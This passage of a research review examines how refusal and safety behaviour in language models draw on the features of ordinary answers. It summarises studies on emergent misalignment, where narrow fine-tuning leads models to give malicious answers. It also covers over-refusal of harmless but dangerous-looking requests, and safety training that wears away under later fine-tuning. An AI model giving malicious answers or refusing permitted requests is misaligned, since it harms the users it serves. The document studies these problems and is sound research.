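The best evidence that features of ordinary answers can support safe behaviour comes from research on a different problem, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give bad advice on one narrow topic can start to give malicious answers on unrelated topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traced this to features for misaligned personas, especially a toxic one, that became more active during training. It also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, which suggests that the earlier training had suppressed that behaviour without erasing it.

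OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked for features that the bad advice had weakened. The researchers used a dictionary of two million features from the GPT-4o base model and took the 1,000 whose activity fell most. They then strengthened each one in the misaligned models to see whether this restored good behavior.

Of the ten features that worked best, seven concerned answers, explanations or advice. The most effective, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, had also lost the most activity. It responded to instructional explanations in web documents and, in conversations, most strongly to the marker that opens every assistant reply. Strengthening it reduced both misaligned and incoherent replies to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, while strengthening the other nine made replies less coherent.

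This feature comes close to the strong reading of reuse. It existed in the base model, it is active in ordinary replies, and steering it changes how the model answers. Answers were clear and practical when the feature was increased, but became abstract and whimsical when it was reduced. The feature also supports good behaviour when training has undermined that behaviour.

However, the study measured misalignment, and a model can refuse harmful requests while behaving badly in other ways. The features can restore good behaviour, but weakening many of the best ones in the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent. The model may not normally depend on them, or other features may replace them. To test whether refusal reuses the assistant feature, researchers would have to weaken that feature in an ordinary chat model and measure both the model's refusals and the quality of its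 answers.

### Safety training without refusal statements

Researchers can also vary how much a refusal resembles an ordinary answer by changing the training data. A typical example in a safety dataset opens with an apology and a statement that the model can't help, then explains the risk in fairly ordinary informative prose. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on the opening alone, the explanation alone, and both together, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. The table gives the share of requests that the models answered.

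| Model and training examples | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless but dangerous-looking, XSTest | Harmless but dangerous-looking, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, statement only | 5% | 1% | 56% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B, explanation only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
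| Mistral-7B, both | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |

The models trained on explanations avoided giving harmful help almost as reliably as the others and answered many more harmless requests. Results were similar on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, where Llama complied with an average of 20 per cent after training on explanations alone and 21 per cent after training on both parts. Models can therefore learn to withhold harmful help without learning a stock refusal statement, which supports treating refusal expression as a separate stage.

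An opening can make a model refuse more harmless requests even if it doesn't mention refusal. When Kim and Kim put a fixed expression of thanks before each explanation, Llama answered only 44 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 71 per cent without it. The model may learn to respond to any dangerous-looking word with the same thanks, then continue with the explanation it learned to write next. Polite openings also occur in helpful replies, so the same words can lead to help or refusal depending on what followed them in training.

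To test this more closely, the researchers added refusal statements only to training examples that contained a particular keyword. Llama then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", the share it answered fell from 88 to 72 per cent, but was still 88 or 90 per cent when the statements were added for any other keyword. The result for "money" is less convincing, because the share fell from 60 to 36 per cent with statements for that word but also fell to 42 per cent with statements for any of the other four.

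Kim and Kim did not examine features, so it remains unknown whether an explanation-only refusal uses more of the features of ordinary answers than an apology does. Their models would suit this question well because they start from the same base model and differ mainly in the wording of 256 examples. However, the results might not apply to commercial models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject produces strong biases in a model's activity, and they warn that studying such models may be a poor substitute for studying chat training.

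### Refusal as an outlier

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that later training removes stock refusals more easily because they have little connection with the rest of a model's language. They call these refusals outliers because the model gives nearly the same unusual reply to very different requests. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful instructions began with the same few words. For ordinary instructions, the most common opening accounted for about 1 per cent of replies.

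The researchers trained a model to answer harmful instructions with a fixed refusal and, in another run, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and it also gave the learned sentence in response to harmful instructions it had not seen. Safety training may therefore need to teach the model very little about harm. If the base model already distinguishes harmful instructions, training only has to teach it which reply to give them, whether that is a refusal or an unrelated sentence.

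Zhang and colleagues also calculated how strongly training on different replies would push on the output weights. The push measured 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary sentence and 7.3 for explanations written for each request. The explanations pushed in a direction almost at right angles to that of the fixed refusal. This suggests that explanations need smaller changes because they are closer to what the model would write anyway. But the measurement covered only four requests and the final set of weights, and the replies differed in length.

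They then tested how well each kind of safety training lasts. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 ordinary ones. The harmful instructions came with fixed refusals, a chat model's usual replies, or natural explanations of why the request was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies before and after the additional training.

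| Base model | Fixed refusals | Usual replies | Natural explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Models trained on natural explanations ended with the fewest harmful replies, but not always because their harmful replies had risen less. Harmful replies rose by 29.9 points in the Qwen model trained on explanations and by 25.6 in the one trained on fixed refusals, but the first still ended lower because it had started lower. Llama was the only model in which harmful replies rose much less with explanations than with fixed refusals, by 25.5 points compared with 38.0.

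The explanations also didn't make the models safe. Even before the additional training, the Llama model gave harmful replies to more than a third of the requests. And an apology whose wording makes it an outlier among a model's replies could still depend on the same internal features for topic, grammar and instructions as any other reply.

The additional training consisted entirely of ordinary instructions, yet it increased harmful replies in every model, so training on helpful answers can affect refusal. The extra training may have changed features or weights that refusals and answers share, or it may have strengthened the tendency to answer until it outweighed a refusal mechanism that had hardly changed. Measuring the features that support refusal before and after the extra training would help to distinguish these explanations. If only the tendency to answer has grown, those features should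 be about as active as before.
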